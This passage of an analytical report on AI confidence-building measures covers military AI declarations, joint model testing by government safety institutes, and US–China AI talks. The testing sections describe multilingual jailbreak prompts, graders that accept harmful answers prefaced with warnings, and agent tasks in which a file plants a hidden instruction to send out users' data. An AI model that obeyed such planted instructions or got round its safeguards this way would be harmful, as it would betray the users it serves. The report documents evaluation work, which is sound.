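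| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The measures became more concrete as the great powers grew less involved. Pathways to Action, which REAIM (2026) adopted, gives states four ways to build confidence: exchanging information on their policies and methods of legal review, holding seminars and table-top exercises, visiting each other's facilities, and considering arrangements for communication in a crisis. All are voluntary, and the visits and information exchanges depend on what national security allows. These measures are much closer to those of the Cold War than anything in the Political Declaration is.

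In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn blame the weak support on the wider breakdown in relations, especially between the United States and Europe. They want middle powers to continue regardless and to take over the Declaration's work of helping less experienced armed forces. This would be worthwhile, but Spain and South Korea cannot learn much about the forces they fear from an exchange with each other. At the end of February 2026, RSIS had seen no sign of a fourth summit.

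### Fielded systems and models

These lists differ from those for general-purpose models, such as the one from the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop, on four points.

| | Lists for military AI | Lists for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A system that armed forces use for a stated purpose | A model that customers adapt to many purposes |
| Holder of the information | A defence ministry | A company |
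| Feared event | Escalation in a crisis | Accident, misuse or loss of control |
| Typical measures | Legal reviews, talks on doctrine, human control | Evaluations, system cards, provenance |

The first difference causes the most trouble. The Declaration calls for testing systems within their "well-defined uses". Engineers can do this for software that spots tanks in aerial photographs, because they know what it is for and what counts as a mistake, but a language model's uses are not bounded in this way. Steene and Jenks warn that the less clearly a state defines a use, the more likely the system is to do something nobody intended. Mallory Stewart, then the State Department's senior arms control official, gave Breaking Defense the example of lawyers who had submitted briefs written with ChatGPT that cited invented cases.

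Who has to agree to a measure depends on who holds the information. A defence minister can order officers to explain a procedure to a foreign delegation, but a model's developer may be the only one who knows what data it was trained on, and the developer has trade secrets to protect.

The lists overlap more in the risks they cover. Pathways to Action lists loss of control as a risk and mentions artificial general intelligence, and the workshop's participants worried about misperception between states. But each danger calls for different information. A government that sees a rival's forces move needs an explanation within minutes from someone who knows those forces' orders. A government worried that a new model could help terrorists make a pathogen needs test results, preferably before the developer releases the model.

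Legal reviews also differ from evaluations in that lawyers judge whether a particular use would be lawful, while evaluators test what the model can do. Human control is harder to classify because a state can announce it as policy, but outsiders cannot see whether a commander weighed a recommendation or simply accepted it.

Table-top exercises, crisis communication and incident reporting appear on both kinds of list. However, Pathways to Action lists incident reporting as a national measure, part of the records a state keeps to trace its own failures. On incidents, its international measures include only a general exchange of lessons learned, so the military texts have no equivalent of the workshop's shared incident database.

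### A commercial language model in a military headquarters

Armed forces already buy general-purpose models. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, Google, Meta and OpenAI have lifted their earlier bans on military use of their models, and such models have made military AI affordable for smaller economies. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for UNIDIR, describes a French agreement with the company Mistral for models and services, and a Chinese combat vehicle that runs on DeepSeek. It also reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, though nobody has confirmed the details.

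Suppose officers in a headquarters use a licensed model to summarise intelligence during a border crisis, and the supplier updates the model overnight. The next morning's summary describes a neighbouring country's routine exercise as preparation for an attack, and the commander puts his forces on alert. The neighbour sees the alert and wonders whether an attack is coming.

Several military measures apply to this case. Steene and Jenks make clear that the Declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Its training measure addresses automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, and might have led the officers to check the summary against the original reports. Its testing measure includes the monitoring of systems that update continuously, so the headquarters should have checked the new version before relying on it. Pathways to Action adds that decision-support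 systems should aid human judgement without replacing it.

Other measures fit less well. The headquarters may have approved the model for summaries, but an officer can still ask it what the enemy intends. Senior officials have to oversee only "high-consequence" applications, and a tool that condenses reports may not seem high-consequence until it has caused an alert. The reviews of weapons and methods of warfare in Pathways to Action might not cover it for the same reason. Defence staff are supposed to be able to audit the model's data sources and design, but the company holds that information, and the ministry will see it only if the contract requires the company to share it.

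The general-purpose measures cover some of the remaining problems. The headquarters would learn from a system card about known weaknesses, such as a tendency to state guesses as facts. Red teaming might show that an adversary could plant a misleading document for the model to read. If the company shared incident reports, the ministry could learn of a fault that a bank or newspaper had noticed after the update before it affected the ministry's own work.

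These measures also have gaps. The card describes the version the company sells to the public, and the headquarters may have a modified one on a secret network. Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks do not show whether a model exaggerates hostile intent. Provenance could help the officers judge a suspicious video, but a summary can be wrong even if every source is authentic. The company may never hear about a failure on a classified system. Grantland and colleagues report that Anthropic's terms forbid violent uses and that the Pentagon was contesting those terms and reviewing the partnership, so a foreign government could hardly rely on them.

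The neighbouring state benefits least from either kind of list. If the two states had a crisis line, it could ask why the other's forces had gone on alert, but the officer who answered might not know that a language model had helped to assess the neighbour's movements, or that the model had changed overnight. Neither kind of list includes a measure that would have informed the neighbour of this beforehand.

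### One list or two

This example is the main argument for merging the lists. The neighbour needs to understand both the model, which the company knows, and its use, which the ministry knows. A single list could call for states to explain how their headquarters handle updates, and could extend incident reporting to military users. Faults may also spread across borders, so armed forces that build on the same openly released model have an interest in hearing what the others find wrong with it. Merging the lists would also help smaller states, because a ministry that buys a model without the staff to examine it would benefit from tests by civilian specialists.

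American officials argued in 2024 for dealing with military AI separately. Military AI is more controversial, partly because many campaigners want a ban on autonomous weapons while the United States, Russia and China all want some freedom to develop them. Breaking Defense reports that the Biden administration deliberately left military uses out of a UN resolution on AI, which then passed by consensus. Stewart added that different subjects need different participants. She valued the Political Declaration because it let governments discuss their difficulties with each other in private, whereas companies and academics have much of the expertise on general-purpose models.

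The outcome in Seoul supports the officials' position. If one sentence on nuclear weapons was enough to keep China from endorsing the Blueprint, the same sentence in a merged text could also have kept China from agreeing to incident reports or tests of commercial models. Merging would also increase the existing worry about helping a rival. A government might share with a foreign safety institute a method for making chatbots more reliable, but hesitate if the agreement named the foreign army as another beneficiary.

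The case for separate negotiations is therefore stronger, but negotiators could still exchange information. A ministry could publish a short equivalent of a system card for its headquarters, listing the tasks officers use language models for, who checks the output and what happens after a model is updated. This would fit the exchange of policies and oversight arrangements in Pathways to Action, which also encourages each state to appoint a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. That person could pass on warnings from companies and civilian testers.

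If such a card named the model, an adversary would know which one to study for weaknesses. But without the name, a neighbouring state that read about a fault in a commercial model could not tell whether the headquarters across the border was using it.

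## 2023–2026: safety summits and government institutes that share evaluations

While foreign and defence ministries drew up lists for military AI, another group of governments began testing general-purpose models and comparing the results. The OpenAI and Berkeley workshop had proposed such exchanges in August 2023. By November 2024, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore had tested the same model and worked out why their scores differed. This counts as adoption among governments that already trusted each other, and China has not taken part.

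### What states agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and the UK government (2023) highlighted that the United States and China were among them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) consists mostly of principles and does not commit any state to sharing its own test results with another. It gives developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encourages them to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities.

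A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies that recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. China had agreed to the Declaration a day earlier but is not listed.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) at the next summit, on 21 May 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, they agreed to support AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) and to share resources and data. In the accompanying Seoul Declaration, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders promised to encourage networks between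 these institutes and took note of companies' safety commitments. China again did not sign the Statement of Intent. It had joined the others in a general text about the risks, but in neither of the two texts about testing.

### From pairs of institutes to a network

Britain and the United States have done the most sensitive sharing. Both announced at Bletchley that they would set up institutes, and in April 2024 they signed a memorandum that allowed them to share researchers and information, according to Hemmadi (2024) in *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests*. The Atlantic Council notes that the EU and the United States announced joint work on evaluation tools in the same month. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* records a similar plan for those two countries' institutes.

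In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Microsoft, Google and xAI have since agreed to give both institutes early access to their models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft also plans to work with institutes in other countries, but it describes that work as sharing testing priorities and methods.

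A wider group launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) names members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had, but they are not separate members of the network.

The network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute had already dropped the word when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*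 (2026) dates to 2025. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.

All ten members still belonged to the network in July 2026, despite the name changes. They met in Seoul that month and completed the network's first guidance on best practice, as described in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from UK AISI, the British institute. The guidance is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and keep logs. The members intend to write more, particularly on AI agents.

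### Three joint testing exercises

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| Second, early 2025 | Singapore, with repeat runs by Australia and Japan; Britain for cybersecurity | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; cyber tests |
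| Third, published July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; Britain, the EU and Australia for cybersecurity | Unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; 119 hacking challenges |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model. They chose easy public tests because they wanted to learn how to test together and did not expect to discover much about the model. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for Britain. The three teams exchanged code and output logs and read the model's transcripts together. They found that the differences came from how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and from limits on how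 much the model could write while reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

On the reading test, the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The British team gave it basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four worked examples to basic instructions, and it scored 77.5. The American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, and it scored 82.7. All three scores are valid, but a government that had seen only the British score would have underestimated what the model could do with better prompting.

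Only the American team ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests, and language became the main subject of the second exercise.

For that exercise the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). An AI grader judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers then checked the grader. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable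 answers to jailbreaking prompts only about half the time.

The grader's ratings differed from the reviewers' on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice. Reviewers also had difficulties, because Canada's institute had translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to describe misuse no longer did.

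Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the network tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark. France had therefore given another government one of its own test sets. This time the members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, so they had much less work reconciling results afterwards.

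The third exercise tested AI agents. In one type of task, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that one agent behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks and the other in 23%. The sample was small, with 156 tasks in each language, each run once. Two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

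Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's reviewers suspected that the agents only seemed safer in Farsi because they were worse at following instructions in it, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia first ran two models with identical settings and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than changes to the prompts or tools. The testers also found faults in the tests by reading the transcripts. One task gave the agent the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

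The network published less about individual models as its tests came closer to real dangers. The pilot report gives the model's name and each institute's scores. The report on the second exercise names both models but does not show which one earned which score, and the third report omits the names too. The American institute also became less prominent. It helped lead the pilot and contributed analysis to the second exercise's cybersecurity strand. It is not among the participants in the third, although the testers used its version of Cybench.

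No Chinese body is listed as a participant in any of the exercises, including the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. In the second exercise, Singapore and Australia ran the network's tests of models in Mandarin.

### What each level of sharing reveals

In February 2026 the network's members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test. They had not settled how much else to share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute addressed that question in July in the Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends openness by default, but with less detail for the public than for trusted governments or the model's developer. Lara Thurnherr of King's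 College London had earlier sorted the same kinds of information by risk in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025). She calls some "no brainers" and puts others in a "gray area" and the rest in a "high trust" category, which she says the UK and US institutes should keep from the network by default.

**Methods** come first because a government can describe what it measures and how it scores answers without revealing anything about a particular model. Thurnherr counts evaluation standards and testing software among the "no brainers" but is more cautious about detailed methods. In a hacking test, prompting as careful as the American team's in the pilot could help an attacker. Methods also give some hint of the tester's worries, since a government is unlikely to develop a careful test for help with nerve agents unless it thinks such help is possible.

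A **test set** of questions about making a pathogen indicates which steps the government considers difficult, and with the answers attached it may serve as instructions. Even a harmless set loses its value if developers train their models on it. Scale AI built a chemistry test with the American institute and withheld the questions to prevent such training, its head of policy told FedScoop. Canada's institute suggests that evaluators who cannot release a dataset explain how they built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples.

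Readers need to know the method and the margin of error to interpret a model's score. In an example from Canada's institute, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might be expected to score from 74% to 89% on similar sets. A score also may not apply in other settings, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Thurnherr places results that an institute shares before a model's release in her most sensitive category, because a leak could help competitors. She also warns that leaked results might point rivals towards research they had not thought promising.

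**Raw transcripts** reveal the most. In the third exercise, they contained the task, every action the agent took with its stated reasons, and the final output. A reader can see whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because a file was broken, and which trick defeated its safeguards. Sharing transcripts also discloses the test questions. Canada's institute would send records of successful jailbreaks only to recipients with an established role in safety, such as the developer or the network's members.

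The pilot's maths results suggest that governments may need to share transcripts before they can trust each other's scores. Rival governments would have more reason to doubt the scores but would be less willing to share transcripts.

### Does sharing among allies help with rivals?

Thurnherr calls transparency by the British and American institutes a potential "confidence building measure", but she means confidence within the network. The transparency would show countries without leading AI companies that the two governments take their responsibilities seriously. She mentions geopolitical competitors mainly as governments that might benefit from a leak.

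Optimistically, the network is preparing methods that rivals can use later. Its testing software and many of its prompts are public, so a Chinese institute could repeat most of the pilot without permission. Agreed methods would be valuable in a first comparison between China and the United States. If results on a test of hacking ability differed as they did on school maths, a rival might suspect deliberate concealment. Shared settings would make that misunderstanding less likely.

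The opposite view is that the network deepens the division between blocs. Its members learn how each other's teams work and write guidance without China, which gives China more reason to develop its own standards. Canada's institute also gives the network's members as an example of governments that could receive sensitive results, so a country outside the network starts without that presumption of trust. Admitting a rival will become harder as members exchange more confidential material.

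The hopeful view is more convincing for evaluation methods. Publishing them excludes nobody, although it builds no confidence until a rival uses them. The worry about blocs applies better to unreleased models and confidential results, but Britain and the United States handle the most sensitive of these bilaterally. The joint exercises have mostly used public tests and openly available models. China has also been absent from the testing group since the Bletchley summit, a year before the network existed.

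A Chinese institute could join an exercise like the second one, in Mandarin and with an open model, without seeing anything secret. It would bring native speakers, whom the network says it needs. The United States hoped in 2026 to exchange testing practices with China directly, and such an exercise would be a modest start. The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as an acceptable answer, which Canada's reviewers found hard even with prompts they had translated themselves. They would probably agree more easily on tests for fraud or stolen passwords than on tests involving political speech or surveillance.

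## 2023–2025: the first US–China talks on AI and the lists experts wrote for them

China took no part in the allies' joint tests, but it discussed AI with the United States directly. The two presidents raised the subject at summits in November 2023 and November 2024, and their officials met once between the summits, in Geneva. The talks produced one shared commitment, about nuclear weapons, and then stopped. Experts in both countries wrote lists of topics for the negotiators, and two of the most detailed appeared in 2025, when no official talks were under way.

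### From Woodside to Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the talks would address the risks of advanced systems and improve safety. But the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) mentions only "government talks on AI", in the same sentence as a working group on narcotics. It also records Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were hurting China's interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement a modest result whose form and substance were still unclear.

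At the summit, the two sides also restored a more traditional confidence-building measure, high-level military communication, including telephone calls between theatre commanders. Nine months earlier, the Chinese military had refused the American defense secretary's call about the balloon. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about "a red phone for AI in case of emergencies", but neither government's account of the summit mentions one.

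American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led officials responsible for science, economic planning, industry and the internet. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, although much of what experts wanted the two countries to discuss was military. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported beforehand that the Americans expected no "deliverables".

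Each government then published its own summary, and AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) covered both. The Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", while the Chinese had protested against American "restrictions and pressure". Both governments called the discussion constructive.

### Why the meeting disappointed

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation had arrived with high hopes. They said the Chinese officials dismissed fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the rules that keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers.

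Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the newspaper two explanations. He said Beijing naturally regarded any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". He also said Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match human abilities across the board, so loss of control seemed abstract to them and had little to do with how China was using AI. Scientists from both countries might persuade Chinese officials that the danger is real, but this would not show them that an American proposal was sincere.

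Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that the Chinese were as uninterested as they claimed. He pointed out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that leaders of the top Chinese laboratories complain of having too little computing power to keep up. The newspaper noted that Beijing has often won concessions in negotiations by presenting itself as the weaker party.

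Chinese accounts are more positive. The foreign ministry's summary, which Geopolitechs published in Chinese and English, describes an in-depth and professional exchange. In it, China supports a leading role for the UN in governing AI and offers to work with the United States on a widely accepted framework. In the Chinese text, the agenda covers AI risks, global governance and other matters of concern to each side, which leaves room for export controls. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes experts who saw the meeting as a way for the two countries to learn from each other's experience of governing AI.

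The American and Chinese accounts agree that China raised export controls but disagree about whether this was a diversion. The American account comes mostly from people who took part in the talks or served in the Biden administration, speaking two years later. The Chinese account comes from a ministry and a state newspaper. China had a clear reason to raise the controls, since the Biden administration had expanded them four times and was now asking China to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. RSIS (2024) concluded soon after the meeting that diplomats could not fully separate AI from the rest of the relationship.

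Later critics have also blamed the choice of delegates. A 2026 Brookings article on cooperation against urgent AI risks attributed the stalemate to a mismatch between political and technical delegates. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a channel run by generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff, backed by no institution with both technical skill and authority over frontier models. The published lists of agencies fit the second description better, since diplomats and White House staff led the American side too.

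### One sentence in Lima, then two years without talks

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account contains almost the same words.

The rest of the AI passage differs between the two readouts, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints together. The American text mentions addressing the risks of AI and improving its safety, and says the leaders called for prudence in military AI. The Chinese text includes none of this. It mentions international cooperation and AI "for good and for all". The Chinese foreign ministry had acknowledged the risks of AI in its summary of the Geneva talks, but neither of its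 accounts of the two summits describes the AI talks as being about risk.

At a press briefing in Lima (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024), Sullivan said that nobody had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to a machine. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to agree on anything in this area, and he thought a simple principle was a good place to start. A reporter asked whether Beijing, which had refused a similar text in Seoul two months earlier, had changed its position. Sullivan replied only that the two countries had reached this agreement since meeting at Woodside.

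The wording may explain part of the change. The Seoul Blueprint also covered the actions that inform and carry out a decision on nuclear use, whereas the Lima sentence covers only the decision. A president could therefore order a launch because an AI system had misread radar data, without breaking the commitment. Both the Los Angeles Times and Bucknall and colleagues describe the Lima agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is much broader than the promise in either government's text.

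The Lima statement is the first AI measure that the United States and China adopted together in this period. It matches one of the thirteen measures that Horowitz and Scharre listed in 2021. It set no date for further talks and did not provide for inspections or exchanges of information, so each side has to trust the other to comply.

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he had no assurance that Donald Trump's incoming administration would carry the agreement forward. He later told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a far more hands-off view of AI and did not seem particularly interested. No official AI talks took place in 2025. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026) that the last official dialogue was in May 2024 and that none followed in the next two years. AI Safety in China's *China-US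 launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls this period a freeze, which ended in May 2026 when Trump and Xi agreed to new talks.

Washington's change of attitude was probably decisive, but Asia Society thinks the way the two governments set up the channel also made it easy to abandon. The presidents had endorsed it, but no agency with technical expertise was responsible for keeping it going.

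### The Brookings roadmap and the Tsinghua dialogue

Graham Webster and Ryan Hass wrote the first of the expert lists that appeared between the Woodside summit and the Geneva talks, *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* (Brookings, 2024). They noted that "AI" could mean anything from self-driving cars to ChatGPT, and that the talks would make no progress unless officials chose specific problems. They chose theirs using judgement and experience of US–China exchanges, without a formal method.

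They proposed that the two governments develop common expectations about testing military systems before using them. They suggested that an early success could be a shared understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions. They also wanted standards for exchanging data, for example on disease or climate, using techniques that let developers train a model without seeing the underlying personal information. They suggested that experts could also make the two countries' labels and watermarks for AI-generated content compatible.

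Webster and Hass advised China not to use the talks to dispute export controls, and the United States not to use them to condemn Chinese surveillance. In Geneva, China raised the controls, and the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI without saying publicly which misuse they meant. Six months later the presidents agreed on the nuclear principle. The roadmap predicted both the failure in Geneva and the later agreement quite well, but that does not show that its advice caused either.

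The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial (track-two) dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Hass and Kahl, 2024), which Brookings published a few weeks before the Geneva talks, described the dialogue's results. The participants had agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, seven months before the presidents did. They had also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and follow international law, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm.

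At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the two teams discussed the first six entries of a glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each government's relevant agencies had published, and did not try to write shared ones. This measure is modest but useful, because if a Chinese official promises human control over "autonomous" weapons, an American needs to know which weapons the promise covers.

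Hass and Kahl suggested that the official talks first discuss military escalation, then dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power grids or the release of dangerous pathogens. They also asked which channels the governments should use to clarify intentions when a deepfake made in one country spreads in the other. Such a channel would resemble the hotline that the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop had proposed.

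The unofficial dialogue outlasted the official one. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes its survival to mutual interest rather than trust, and adds that it can explore subjects before either government has a settled position. Other unofficial groups were meeting too. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports on one that met at about the time of the Geneva talks. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* argued that such channels could achieve much more than official talks, which faced political and institutional constraints. However, although the experts could agree on the nuclear principle among themselves, only the two presidents could state it on behalf of their governments.

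### Looking for agreement in the documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues tried to find common ground more systematically in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, company white papers and reports on new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public.

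Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of governance each discussed, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University archive of AI policy. Two authors then separately graded how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there were also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

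| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Poor performance in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing |
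| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

A moderate grade can cover large differences between the two countries. Both mention AI that could help someone make chemical weapons. A test by a Chinese state-linked institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, listed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography, so a model could pass by refusing to discuss them. A 2023 American executive order instead considered how much a model would help someone build a weapon beyond what they could already find on the internet. The paper also found some Chinese concern about AI escaping human control but far more discussion of it in the United States, which fits the American accounts of the Geneva talks.

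The weak grade for disclosure is a bad sign for confidence-building measures, because system cards and incident reports both depend on disclosure. The United States and China agree that users know too little about AI systems, but agree much less about who should disclose what.

Siddiqui and colleagues make four recommendations:

- The two governments should discuss which dangerous abilities to test for and how to keep advanced models away from non-state groups, including by preventing the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
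- Technical experts should discuss standards for reliability and adversarial testing, limited to the safety of commercial products.
- The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, should involve Chinese companies or hold separate talks with them.
- Track-two groups should take up newer ideas, such as registering models and using AI to make other AI safer.

Much of the study's American material is now out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and many of those came from the 2023 order, which the second Trump administration rescinded. The study acknowledges this, and also that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable. Two governments can both require companies to test their models and still refuse to share the results with each other.

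### What rivals can share without losing much

Bucknall and colleagues began with the dangers of sharing research with a rival, and judged that cooperation would be easier on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification here means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a developer says it used to train a model, without necessarily revealing anything else. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed foreign observation flights over their territory using only sensors of an agreed resolution. Developing verification tools jointly could also make each side more willing to trust them. To guard against a hidden backdoor, the two sides could publish the code and pay outsiders who find flaws in it. But methods for proving how a program will behave do not yet work on language models, and methods for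 checking how chips are used are at an early stage.

Protocols record what both sides already know, so they reveal little. One suggestion is a common definition of an AI incident, which the 2023 workshop had failed to produce. Each country could then run its own reporting system and still understand the other's reports. Another is a standard for protecting model weights that describes what good security requires while letting each company keep its own arrangements secret.

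Bucknall and colleagues do not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. A topic can do well in their assessment because nobody has much to lose by cooperating on it, and for the same reason that cooperation may do little to reassure a rival.

### The scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists from China and Western countries to ask what would prevent the worst outcomes from AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes their 2023 statement, in which the scientists warned that preventing unacceptable risks would take coordinated global action. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governments to fund academic and nonprofit work in at least the same proportion. In their 2024 statement, they warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within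 our lifetimes".

At the Beijing meeting that produced the second statement, the scientists also set out "red lines" that no AI system should cross. The two that Siddiqui and colleagues mention prohibit a system from copying itself without human involvement and from deceiving regulators. Red lines are closer to arms control than to confidence-building, so rivals would want a way to check that the other side was respecting them. Bucknall and colleagues report that participants at a later meeting in Venice identified verification as a subject for joint research.

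Chinese scientists signed these warnings about loss of control while, by the American account, Chinese officials in Geneva were calling such fears academic. But the scientists did not speak for their government, and their agreement did not lead officials to negotiate on red lines in the following year.

### Which measures should come first?

| List | First choice | How the authors chose |
|---|---|---|
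| Webster and Hass | A statement that only humans decide on nuclear launch | Concrete enough for an early success |
| Hass and Kahl | Talks on military AI and escalation | Years of unofficial discussion |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Talks on dangerous capabilities; standards for products | Overlap between published documents |
| Bucknall and colleagues | Verification research; protocols | Small risk of helping or informing a rival |
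| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Red lines, then ways to check them | Severity of the danger |

The two 2025 papers, both of which Saad Siddiqui helped to lead, differ less on evaluations than they seem to. Siddiqui and colleagues put tests for dangerous abilities at the top of the governments' agenda, while Bucknall and colleagues put evaluations among the harder things to share. But Siddiqui and colleagues want the governments to agree on which abilities to test for and which results should cause alarm. That agreement would be a protocol in Bucknall and colleagues' sense, and neither side would have to hand over its test questions.

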